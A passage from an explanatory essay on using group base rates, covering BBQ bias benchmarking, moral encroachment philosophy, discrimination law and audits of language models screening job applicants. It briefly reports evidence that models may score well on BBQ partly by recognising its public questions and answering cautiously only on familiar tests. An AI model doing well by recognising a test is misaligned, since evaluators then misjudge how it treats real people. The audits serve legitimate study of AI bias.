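which is above 0 only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a mistake costs as much as a correct answer gains, the threshold is 50% and any leaning is enough. If a mistake costs nine times as much, as a false accusation might, the threshold is 90%, and even the 4 to 1 odds about the surgeon fall short. (Some philosophers go further and argue that the moral stakes affect what we may believe, as well as what we may say.) "Not known" can therefore be the right answer for a model that has a perfectly accurate prior and uses it.

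The reply is less convincing for the BBQ questions that ask who "probably" has a trait. If the groups really do differ in that trait, naming the more likely person is a reasonable answer, but BBQ still marks it wrong. A better test would also let the model give a probability, so that it could express a leaning without accusing anyone.

However, the objection applies only where a real difference exists. Parrish and colleagues chose stereotypes for the harm they had caused, not for their accuracy, and one of their templates uses the belief that Jewish people are greedy. Even a real difference may have been measured in the wrong population. Another template describes an Icelandic man and a Guinean man in a computer shop and asks which of them has never used a computer. National rates of computer use may well differ, but they don't describe the people who go to computer shops.

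### BBQ and newer models

Developers still use BBQ. Anthropic included it in its June 2026 report on its model Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's responses to prompts about bias as similar to those of earlier models. Anthropic reported the same for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that month. Such comparisons can show whether bias has grown between models. But BBQ has been public for years, so a model may do well partly because it recognises the questions.

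In *Breaking the Benchmark*, Eskandari Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2025) tested for this by rewriting ambiguous BBQ questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each one into longer, more realistic scenarios with different people, while keeping the stereotype and leaving the question unanswerable. Three other models then checked each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed that the text didn't contain the answer. About 64% of the material passed this check.

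Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several smaller open models. The models named someone more often in the rewritten scenarios than in the originals. They also did up to 14% worse on less-studied subjects, such as age, disability and appearance, than on gender and race. The researchers suggest that models have learned to answer cautiously on familiar tests but rely on stereotypes when the wording changes.

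The result is good evidence that a BBQ score may not predict how a model handles ordinary text, but weaker evidence of stereotyping. The main measure counted every answer that named a person, including answers that went against the stereotype. Some of the rewritten questions may also have been answerable after all. Two people who checked a sample of 600 agreed with the model judges between 71% and 89% of the time, depending on the checker and the subject. A longer story also gives a model more details to misread, so memorising the original questions is not the only possible explanation for the result.

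### Condemning a judgement based on base rates

People often object when someone else uses a group rate, even if they use it themselves. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked which was more likely to be a doctor. 93% said the two were equally likely. They then read about "Person X", who said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and rated that statement for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence, giving it an average of 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 7.

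Cao and colleagues argue that Person X is right, because nurses also perform some surgery, such as removing skin cancers. Suppose one person is a doctor and the other a nurse, with prior odds of 2 to 1 that the man is the doctor. Suppose also that doctors are 20 times as likely as nurses to have performed surgery. If we learn that the man performed surgery, the odds that he is the doctor become 40 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If we learn this about the woman instead, the odds that she is the doctor become 10 to 1, or about 91%. When Cao and colleagues asked other participants for probabilities instead of opinions about Person X, those participants also favoured the man.

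But Person X is right only if gender still helps predict whether someone is a doctor once we know they performed surgery. If nurses never performed surgery, anyone who did would be a doctor, and the man and woman would be equally likely to be one. This matters for *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, which repeated the experiments in September 2026 with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

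The researchers first asked each model about the doctor and the nurse from the hospital example, in 420 separate conversations. With no other information, GPT-4o's median estimate that the man was the doctor was 73%, and Claude's was 67%. They also told the models that one of the two had performed surgery, and asked for a new estimate and for the percentages of doctors and nurses who perform surgery. Given this information, both models put a much higher probability on the person who had operated being the doctor.

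The main test put both tasks in the same conversation, and the researchers ran it 840 times with each model. The models estimated whether a man or a woman was the pilot rather than the flight attendant, before and after learning that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. After some unrelated trivia questions, they read about the man and woman who had both performed surgery, and rated Person X. The median ratings were:

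| | Median rating of Person X (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| People in the original study | 3 to 4, depending on the quality rated |
| GPT-4o | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 |

Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and for justice all 840 times. The researchers call this hypocrisy because the models condemned someone for using base rates about doctors just after using base rates about pilots themselves.

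The models' answers are easier to defend than that charge suggests, given their own figures. In at least 99% of the conversations about doctors and nurses, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. If that were true, knowing who performed surgery would make gender irrelevant, and Person X would be wrong. A model can consistently use a base rate when little else is known and object to its use once other facts have made it irrelevant. The models were wrong about nursing, though, and they didn't follow their own assumption reliably. When the researchers asked for percentages about surgery first, Claude was 100% sure every time that whoever had operated was the doctor, but when those questions came last, its median estimate was 95%.

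This defence doesn't work for a preliminary experiment about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. Person X said, for example, that a man who had poured concrete was more likely to be a construction worker than a woman who had done the same. Plenty of people pour concrete without doing it for a living, so the base rate still matters. In the original version of this experiment, people were roughly neutral about Person X, and at least a third agreed with the statement for each job. Both models rated Person X well below the midpoint for all three jobs, even though the statistics support the judgement. The experiment doesn't show that the models contradicted themselves, because the researchers didn't ask them for their own probabilities.

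In another preliminary experiment, the researchers told the models they had money to share with Person X. Claude gave 15 cents when Person X said the man and the woman were equally likely to be the doctor, and nothing when Person X favoured the man. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents in both cases, despite its low ratings.

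## Moral and legal objections to acting on accurate group rates

Even if a group rate is true, comes from the right population and adds information beyond the facts about the individual, the argument for favouring the likelier candidate still depends on its fourth premise, that accuracy should be the goal of the decision. For some decisions, many philosophers reject that premise, and some laws in the United States and Europe conflict with it.

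### John Hope Franklin at the Cosmos Club

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the night before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. As he walked through the club, a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin was the club's first Black member and still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black men.

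Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, uses the story to set out a dilemma. The woman clearly made some kind of error, but she didn't neglect the base rate, because a Black man in the lobby was very likely to be an attendant. Gendler concludes that a society structured by race seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable". People who want to treat everyone equally must either ignore rates they know or work to suppress the associations that come with them.

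There is evidence that people do ignore such rates. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, participants accepted that insurers could charge more in riskier neighbourhoods, but most of them, especially liberals, rejected the same figures after learning that the risk was correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial mix. As evidence that holding associations back is mentally taxing, Gendler cites experiments in which white students did worse on a test of self-control after talking to a Black experimenter than after talking to a white one. This evidence is weaker, since large replications have cast doubt on the idea that self-control runs down with use.

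The real incident isn't a clean test of the fourth premise, because Franklin was wearing a suit and all the attendants wore uniforms. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu removes this complication by imagining a club where guests and staff both wear formal dress. On a busy night there are 500 guests, of whom 5 are Black, and 50 staff, all Black. Agnes, a member, sees a well-dressed Black man and tells her friend that he is on the staff. The probability that she is right is 50/55, or 91%. If the staff wore uniforms and only two had taken them off, the probability that a Black man out of uniform was on the staff would be 2/7, or 29%. The woman who approached Franklin therefore overlooked individuating information of a kind that Agnes didn't have.

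### Raising the standard of evidence

The dilemma assumes that a probability of 91% is enough to make Agnes's belief rational. Basu denies this. On her view, evidence E justifies believing a claim p only if

P(p | E) ≥ t,

and the threshold t depends on what is at stake. The cost of a wrong answer likewise determined how sure a model should be before naming someone in a BBQ question, but Basu's threshold applies to what people may believe, not just to what they may say. Philosophers call the view that moral stakes can raise this threshold moral encroachment.

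Basu holds that a belief about a person can wrong that person, even if nobody acts on it. The weather can't be wronged, and a 90% chance of rain is enough for believing that it will rain. She compares Agnes to a man who believes that women are bad drivers but promises never to treat a woman differently because of it. The promise doesn't make the belief less insulting. She also thinks a higher percentage wouldn't make Agnes's belief acceptable, which suggests that the objection is about more than the risk of error.

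Hirvelä calls this the radical version of moral encroachment. In the moderate version, the stakes come from the actions that a belief licenses. Hirvelä counts Moss as a moderate. Moss holds that anyone who infers something about a person from a group statistic must keep in mind that the person may be an exception. Agnes doesn't do this when she says, without qualification, that the man is staff. Moss applies the requirement to opinions about probabilities as well as to outright beliefs.

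People can't always withhold judgement when a higher threshold requires it. Agnes can look for someone behind the coat check, but an employer with one vacancy and two applicants must choose one of them, and needs a reason that doesn't depend on being certain about either.

### Who bears the mistakes

In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger asks what happens if the assumption is false. By "accepting" a claim, she means no longer taking into account that it might be false. She argues that someone may accept a claim on statistical evidence only if being certain of it wouldn't change which action is best.

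In the imaginary club, the odds that the man is staff are 10 to 1, so approaching him is worthwhile if the harm of a mistake is less than ten times the benefit of getting a coat quickly. Bolinger grants that a single mistake might be a small matter. But when people assume that Black people at the club are staff, every mistake falls on the same five Black guests and none on the other 495. Those five are likely to meet similar errors at hotels and restaurants. Together these errors deprive them of chances to show authority and status, which limits their opportunities. Someone who knows that many others make the same inference has a stronger reason not to add to the harm.

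The account explains why some generalisations seem harmless. Suppose Franklin goes to a Halloween party dressed as an attendant, at a club where everyone else in that uniform is staff. A woman who hands him her coat check makes the same mistake as the woman at the Cosmos Club, but he chose a signal with a well-known meaning and could easily have avoided it, whereas he can't avoid the signal people take from his race. The chance to correct an error matters too. If a member sees Franklin from a distance and knows she can check for a staff nameplate before speaking to him, Bolinger thinks she may assume that he is staff and walk over, since at worst she wastes a few steps.

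By the same reasoning, a model's guess about an applicant is easier to justify if someone will check it than if it leads to an automatic rejection. A widely used model could also create the pattern on its own, by making the same inference for thousands of employers.

The argument depends on the size of the combined harm, and not everyone thinks that acting on the rate causes most of it. In *Racial Profiling*, Risse and Zeckhauser (2004) argue that some police use of race is neither unfair nor a violation of rights under conditions they specify. They attribute much of the hurt to the wider racism that a police stop reminds people of. This reply is weaker for jobs and loans, where a rejection harms the applicant even if they never learn the reason.

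### Must an estimate match the group rate?

These points about outright beliefs don't settle whether a rational person's estimate has to match the group rate. Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, argue that it doesn't. They imagine someone who reads a reliable study of 500 women who work at universities, of whom 150 are faculty and 350 are administrative assistants. The reader then meets Mary, who is about to start work at a university, and wonders whether she will be a faculty member.

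Under Bayes' rule, the estimate depends on the study and on what the reader believed beforehand. We can represent those earlier beliefs as imaginary observations of a women who are faculty and b who are assistants. The estimate is then

(a + 150) / (a + b + 500).

A reader who starts with 10 imaginary women of each kind gives Mary a 31% chance of being faculty. One who starts with 300 imaginary faculty and 100 assistants gives her a 50% chance. Both readers obey the laws of probability and update correctly. Babic and Johnson King argue that the second reader can justify the higher starting point by caring more about underrating a woman who is faculty than about overrating one who isn't. They say an even starting point isn't neutral, because it treats the two errors as equally bad. They conclude that the reluctance to rely on group rates that seems morally required can also be rational, so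 morality and rationality needn't conflict.

They don't claim that people can reject a rate no matter how much evidence supports it. If the study had covered 50,000 women with the same split, even the reluctant reader's estimate would be 30.4%. The reply therefore helps most when data are scarce, and does little against a rate from a large official survey, such as women's 87.3% share of American nurses.

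It also makes the estimate depend on how harmful an error would be, which is a problem when people use the estimate for another purpose. A university planning its office space needs to know how many new employees will be faculty, and an estimate of 50% would mislead it. The reader could instead put the chance at 30% and take care not to talk to Mary as if she were an assistant. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) develop a related position in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, where they argue that evidence sometimes permits more than one attitude and that other considerations can guide the choice.

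### Does moral encroachment deny the evidence?

Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, argue that the laws of probability prevent us from being generous to everyone. Suppose Victor is visiting a company where he knows that 10 of the 1,000 women are managers. He hears one of them, Joan, talking in the corridor, but nothing she says suggests whether she is a manager. The probabilities he gives the 1,000 women of being managers must add up to 10, so they must average 1%. If he raises Joan's to 30%, the average for the other 999 falls to 0.97%. He can be more generous to Joan only by being less generous to others, and it is hardly fair to favour her because he happened to hear her.

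Babic and Johnson King set such cases aside because we usually know something that distinguishes one person from another. Goodsell and Hawthorne reply that this makes no difference, because evidence can justify giving Joan a higher probability than her colleagues, but any increase beyond what the evidence supports still disadvantages someone else.

Goodsell and Hawthorne also describe a club that has always refused to admit non-white members. One morning its racist owner has an unforeseeable change of heart and admits Jacob, its first non-white member. Jerry, who knows only the old policy, assumes that Jacob is staff and demands that Jacob bring him his coat. The day before, the same reasoning would have given Jerry knowledge. Goodsell and Hawthorne think it absurd to call his belief unjustified, because people could then hardly rely on any stable rule. In their view, the wrong lies mainly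 in the demand.

They support this with the case of Sally, a union organiser who belongs to the same ethnic group as most of another club's staff. She assumes that Jim, who is also in that group, works there, and introduces herself in the hope of recruiting him. Jim is actually an eminent scholar and a member of the club. Sally makes the same inference as Agnes, yet it is far from clear that she has wronged him.

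Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, worries that moral encroachment would justify odd combinations of beliefs. It might be kind for a teacher to expect half the class to do better than average while declining to form a view of the other half, but it isn't rational. Refusing to apply group rates to individuals can also hide injustice. Part of what is wrong with the high imprisonment rate of Black Americans is that it raises each Black person's chance of going to prison, and nobody can recognise that wrong without applying the rate to individuals.

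Gardiner faults Agnes's belief on evidential grounds, not moral ones. Agnes had evidence that the man was probably staff, but she concluded that he was staff. Someone who names the man as the surgeon because the odds are 4 to 1 makes the same mistake.

These objections make a strong case against changing probabilities for moral reasons. But they don't support the fourth premise, because they don't settle what anyone should do with a correct probability. For example, Agnes could put the chance at 91% and still decide not to hand the man her ticket.

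### Generalisations that help people

If the harm from an error can raise the amount of evidence needed for a belief, it should also be able to lower it. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* applies this idea to the finding that American doctors are more likely to undertreat the pain of Black patients. James, a Black man, comes to an emergency room with a sore shoulder. It is his fourth visit in a month, the hospital sees many people seeking opioids, and the examination finds nothing wrong. The doctor doesn't believe him. On this argument, the harm of ignoring yet another Black patient's pain means the doctor should need less evidence to believe James.

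So a moral objection to using group rates can turn into a reason for using one. However, this rate describes doctors' mistakes, not how often Black patients are in pain. A doctor who learns that colleagues tend to dismiss patients like James has an ordinary reason to distrust a first impression, even if the threshold stays the same.

The paper responds by imagining Jack, a white patient with the same symptoms, who arrives at a time of day when doctors tend to undertreat everyone. The statistical evidence is equally strong in both cases, but the paper claims that the doctor has an extra moral reason to believe James. This is the least convincing step. If James and Jack are equally likely to be in pain, Jack could fairly ask why the doctor needs more evidence to believe him.

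### Treating people as individuals

People who object to acting on group rates often say that everyone deserves to be treated as an individual. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer doubts that any judgement avoids generalising. For example, an employer trusts an applicant's exam results because people with good results have usually done well, and a court trusts an eyewitness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right.

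In a standard legal puzzle, a bus injures someone in a town where the Blue Bus Company owns 90% of the buses. Most people think that a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that figure alone. Yet if two companies owned equal numbers of buses, many would accept the word of a witness who is right 80% of the time and says that the bus was blue. The witness's evidence seems to be about this particular bus, but its value also depends on a rate, which is lower than the 90% in the first case. If Schauer is right, judging people by their group can't be wrong merely because it uses a generalisation.

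In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson interprets the demand to treat people as individuals more narrowly. On his account, it means respecting them as people who shape their own lives. This requires giving reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of how they have done so, and not judging their choices in a way that belittles their ability to choose for themselves.

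On this account, the exam result and the applicant's sex both support generalisations, but the exam result also reflects what the applicant has done. An employer may consider a group rate alongside the applicant's record but may not ignore the record. This resembles the third premise, except that the employer owes it to the applicant to read the record, even if doing so would improve predictions too little to justify the effort.

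Eidelson's account explains why it was wrong to ignore Franklin's suit. It gives less reason to fault Agnes, who had no evidence of what the man in formal dress had done with his life. It also doesn't rule out using a group rate when an application reveals nothing else relevant. Bolinger's concern about repeated errors still applies in both cases.

### How acting on a rate can sustain it

Acting on an accurate group rate can also keep it accurate. Arrow's theory of statistical discrimination allowed for this, and Coate and Loury (1993) made the mechanism precise in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* In their model, workers decide whether to pay for training. Employers can't see who has trained, only each applicant's group and the result of an imperfect test.

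Suppose that trained applicants pass the test 40% of the time and get an unclear result 60% of the time. Untrained applicants fail 80% of the time and get an unclear result 20% of the time. The job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000 within each group. An untrained employee costs the employer four times what a trained one brings in, so the employer can expect to profit from hiring someone with an unclear result only if the chance that they have trained is above 80%.

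The two groups are identical, but employers accept unclear results from one and reject them from the other:

| | Employers accept unclear results | Employers reject unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of a job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training to the worker | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Share of the group who train | 80% | 40% |
| Share of unclear results that come from trained applicants | 92% | 67% |

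Workers train if it costs them less than it is worth, so 80% of one group train and 40% of the other. The employers' own 80% standard then justifies both policies, since 92% is above it and 67% is below it. In the hiring game with fictional villages, a model could believe in a difference that didn't exist, whereas a model trained on data from this labour market would correctly learn a real one. But this difference exists only because employers act on it. If they accepted unclear results from both groups, and workers knew this, 80% of each group would train. A single employer can't bring this about, because workers respond to what employers in general do.

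Forcing employers to hire at equal rates may or may not help. Suppose the disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of applicants, and a rule requires employers to hire 84% of each group. 80% of each group might then train. But employers who still expect few trained applicants from the disadvantaged group could meet the quota by also hiring three-quarters of its members who fail the test. An untrained worker from that group would then have an 80% chance of a job, so training would be worth only $2,000, and just 20% would train. Coate and Loury call this outcome patronising. They prove that accurate beliefs can sustain a gap between identical groups, but they don't show that any particular real gap arose this way.

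Acting on a group rate can distort the records without changing people's behaviour. Suppose that 5% of people in each of two districts carry drugs. If police search 2,000 people in one district and 1,000 in the other, they will make 100 arrests in the first and 50 in the second. If they divide the next year's searches in proportion to those arrests, they will get the same figures again. The arrest totals seem to confirm the policy, but the share of searches that find drugs would show that people in both districts carry drugs at the same rate.

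*Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* (2023) argues that nobody should project a social statistic into the future without understanding why it holds. The paper uses this principle to distinguish racial profiling from affirmative action. Both rely on statistics about race, but profiling can reinforce the conditions that produced its statistics, while affirmative action aims to change them. An employer therefore needs to know whether a rate is correct and whether using it will help to maintain it.

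### Why accuracy was no defence in *Manhart* and *Test-Achats*

Courts considered whether employers may act on accurate group rates before language models existed. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required female employees to pay 14.84% more into their pension fund than men on the same salary, because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted that the generalisation was true but ruled the policy illegal.

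The Court relied on the wording of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any "individual" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Many women die earlier than the average man, and these women had paid the higher contributions without receiving the extra years of pension. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that even a true generalisation about a class is not a sufficient reason to disadvantage a person it doesn't fit.

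The Department argued that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would subsidise women's pensions. The Court answered that insurance always makes some people subsidise others, as when healthy employees help pay for the care of unhealthy ones. It also pointed out that life expectancy differs by race, and that nobody thought Title VII would allow employers to set contributions by race. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Court applied the same reasoning to a plan that took equal contributions but paid women less each month.

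In these cases, the employer's estimates were accurate for each sex as a group, much like a calibrated risk score, but the Court still held that basing the decision on sex was unlawful. This amounts to rejecting the fourth premise for employee pensions.

The European Union reached a similar result for insurance. A 2004 directive required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums, but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the exception, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, with effect from 21 December 2012.

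The reasoning in *Test-Achats* was narrower than in *Manhart*. The directive's stated aim was equal premiums, and an exception with no end date could defeat that aim indefinitely. The judges therefore found the exception incompatible with that aim and with the guarantees of sex equality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, without needing to find fault with the insurers' statistics.

### Where the law still allows group statistics

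Neither *Manhart* nor *Test-Achats* banned group statistics in general. *Manhart* covers employers, and most US states still let insurers consider sex when they sell life or car insurance directly to the public. Federal law bars health insurers from charging women more in the individual and small-group markets, but lets them charge older adults up to three times as much as younger ones. European insurers may also use age. After *Test-Achats*, the European Commission advised that car insurers could go on using engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size affects risk in its own right.

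US employers can sometimes use a group rate when they have no practical way to judge individuals. *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985) concerned the retirement age of flight engineers. The Supreme Court said that an employer who sets an age limit to protect safety must show either that almost everyone above the limit would be unable to do the job safely, or that testing people individually would be highly impractical. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but none for race.

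Even a large relative difference between two groups may not be enough to justify a government treating them differently. Oklahoma used to let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. According to the state's figures, police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving and 0.18% of women the same age. Men were 11 times as likely to have been arrested, but 98% of them hadn't been. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court found the link between being male and drunk driving too weak to justify the law.

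### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, such as race or sex. The pension plan in *Manhart* is an example, even though the Department had no hostility towards women. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high-school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company hadn't shown that they were related to job performance.

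Suppose an employer's screening model rejects applicants with career gaps, and as a result accepts 60 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women. Women's acceptance rate is half of men's, and federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of disparate impact. Under a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the employer must then show that the rule is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the applicants can win by identifying an equally useful alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

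An employer accused of disparate impact can defend a rule about career gaps by showing that it predicts performance, but one that marks women down for being women has no defense in the fact that the average difference between men and women is real.

The 1991 law also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different pass marks, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out using Phelps's formula, which turned the same score of 70 into 65 for one group and 60 for the other. It also rules out setting different pass marks to make the groups' error rates match.

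The US federal government has sharply reduced its enforcement of disparate-impact law. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order's rationale is that such liability pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints against employers, decided that by the end of September 2025 it would close its pending cases that rested only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive its funding.

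However, an executive order can't repeal an act of Congress. As of late 2026, Title VII still prohibits unjustified disparate impact, and workers can bring their own suits against employers. Private suits already involve automated screening. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that applicants could proceed as a group with a claim that Workday's software had a disparate impact on people aged 40 and over. The ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminated.

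State law matters more as federal agencies withdraw. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring if the effect is to discriminate against protected groups, and from using postcodes as a proxy for those groups. The EU also bans unjustified disparate impact, which European lawyers call indirect discrimination. The executive order left the US ban on disparate treatment in place, so a US employer still can't use an accurate statistic about women to justify rejecting a woman because of her sex.

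## The counterfactual test and what audits of hiring decisions found

A single rejection rarely shows whether race or sex made a difference, because nobody can see how the same applicant would have fared in another group. The counterfactual test makes that comparison possible. An auditor writes a candidate's file and makes a copy that differs only in the candidate's group. The copy may state the group outright ("Gender: female") or signal it with a name. The auditor gives both versions to the model with the same job description and instructions, and records its decisions.

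One file is weak evidence, so the auditor repeats the procedure with many files and jobs, and runs each file several times if the system can give different answers to the same input. When the model compares two candidates, the auditor also varies their order, because some models tend to pick whoever comes first. Finally, the auditor compares how often the model selects candidates from each group.

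Suppose a model screens 1,000 files, each once with a woman's name and once with a man's. It accepts 260 files under both names, 40 only under the woman's name and 20 only under the man's. The acceptance rates are 30% for women and 28% for men, a gap of two percentage points, but changing the name changes the decision for 60 files. If 30 of those files were accepted only under the woman's name and 30 only under the man's, the gap would be zero, but changing the name would still change 60 decisions.

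### Fictitious applicants and human employers

Economists used this method on human employers long before language models existed. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés with distinctively Black or white names. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points over the 6.5% rate for Black names. In a later experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a smaller gap of 1.6 points within employers.

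These experiments are called correspondence studies because the employer and the applicant have contact only in writing. A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice, so researchers usually send different résumés, assign the names at random and compare averages. A model has no memory of a separate conversation, so an auditor can show it the same résumé twice, changing only the name.

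### The log discrimination ratio

Many audits report their results as a log discrimination ratio:

log discrimination ratio = ln (selection rate of one group / selection rate of the other).

In the example with 1,000 files, the log ratio is ln(30/28), or 0.07. A value of 0 means the model selects both groups equally often. To turn a log ratio back into a ratio, we raise e (about 2.718) to that power. A log ratio of +0.119 for women compared with men gives e^0.119 = 1.126, so the model selects women about 13% more often. The log ratio for men compared with women is −0.119, which means the model selects men about 11% less often.

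If a model must choose between a man and a woman who are otherwise identical, a 13% advantage in the odds (1.126 to 1) gives her only a 53% chance of being chosen, compared with 47% for him.

### An audit of 177 occupations

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation they generated 100 candidates whose education, experience, grades and skills varied in line with US labour data. They made eight copies of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not disabled, and stated these attributes in a block near the top. Each model then chose one candidate from each of 400 pairs per occupation, making 70,800 choices in total.

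The two candidates in a pair also differed in their qualifications. To separate the effects, Wang, Shen and Thaler fitted the equation

ln [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = β × (difference in group) + weights × (differences in qualifications) + effect of order.

Here β is the log discrimination ratio, which measures the advantage of belonging to the group when everything else is equal. For the 20 models that had been through post-training, it was +0.119 for women, +0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates. Among otherwise identical candidates, these models therefore chose women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than those without a disability. All 20 favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but some favoured disabled candidates and others disfavoured them.

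The advantage for women was about as large as the effect of one extra year of education. The models gave much more weight to work experience, and the same estimates imply that less than three months of extra experience would cancel the advantage.

Wang, Shen and Thaler compared the models with human employers, using a review of 169 correspondence studies from several countries:

| | Human employers | Models after post-training |
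|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more often | 13% more often |
| Black candidates, compared with white | 32% less often | 9% more often |
| Disabled candidates, compared with others | 41% less often | 6% less often |

(The figure for Black candidates is 9% here instead of 8% because this comparison averages the models' separate results.)

The sizes in the two columns are not strictly comparable, because an employer can call back both applicants or neither, but the models had to choose one. The race result is harder to dismiss, because the models and the employers leaned in opposite directions.

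### What post-training does to the preference

Ten of the post-trained models had a publicly available base model for comparison. The next table gives the log discrimination ratios before and after post-training, along with the years of education that would have the same effect as each ratio, calculated from the study's published estimates.

| | Log ratio, base models | Log ratio, after post-training | In years of education, before | In years of education, after |
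|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.026 | +0.126 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black candidates | +0.019 | +0.096 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled candidates | −0.035 | −0.087 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. Wang, Shen and Thaler conclude that post-training amplifies the role of group identity, which is true for an applicant assessed by one of these models.

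The last two columns support a milder reading, in which much of the amplification may come from models learning to do the task at all. Base models haven't learned to follow instructions, and they chose between candidates almost at random, so they could hardly show a strong preference for anything. Post-training also made the models respond three to five times as strongly to every qualification. Relative to education, the advantages for women and Black candidates barely grew, and the penalty for disabled candidates shrank by almost half. The base estimates are small and uncertain, so the conversions are rough, but all three preferences already had the same direction before post-training.

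Post-training moved disability in the opposite direction from race and gender. Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for a reason in the data used to post-train OLMo 3, the only family in their sample whose training data is fully open. Among 110,295 examples about safety, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The difference was larger in conversations that argued for a group's equal standing, which were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This shortage is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it by adding such examples and retraining the model.

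### Two patterns that resemble statistical discrimination

Wang, Shen and Thaler found two patterns behind the averages. First, post-trained models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same skills. Raising a candidate's average skill level by one standard deviation added 0.19 to the log-odds for a white man without a disability, but 0.32 for a similar woman. An evaluator might give a group extra credit after concluding that earlier employers or schools had held it to a higher standard.

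Human employers don't always do this. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a better résumé helped applicants with white names substantially but gave those with Black names no comparable gain, according to the summary in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026).

The second pattern appeared when candidates had no work experience. Their résumés also lacked skills, because skills were described under each past job. Women's advantage over otherwise identical men fell from about 15% to 10%, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew from 7% to 11%. The advantage for Black candidates also fell slightly, but this could be due to chance. In Phelps's formula, an employer relies most on the group mean when individual evidence is poor, so a model that used lower means for women and disabled people would produce changes like these.

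Something other than lower expectations must favour women in the models' choices. An employer who only expected less of women would rank a woman with a thin résumé below a man with the same one, but these models still preferred the woman. Lower expectations may still partly offset whatever favours her.

Both patterns come from the models' choices, which don't show whether the beliefs behind them are true. Wang, Shen and Thaler say that the accuracy of those beliefs "remains open", and that the behaviour could be rational inference or harmful bias. They couldn't tell which from their data, because the candidates were invented and had no job performance to check. However, the penalty for disabled candidates was larger in occupations that employ more disabled people, which counts against a simple base-rate explanation. A model that took a group's presence in a job as a sign of suitability should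 have penalised them less in those occupations.

### A change of direction after 2023

Gao, Jiang and Yan followed the original correspondence studies more closely. They wrote 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name, matched them to about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, and asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. They presented one candidate at a time, and the models answered yes or no.

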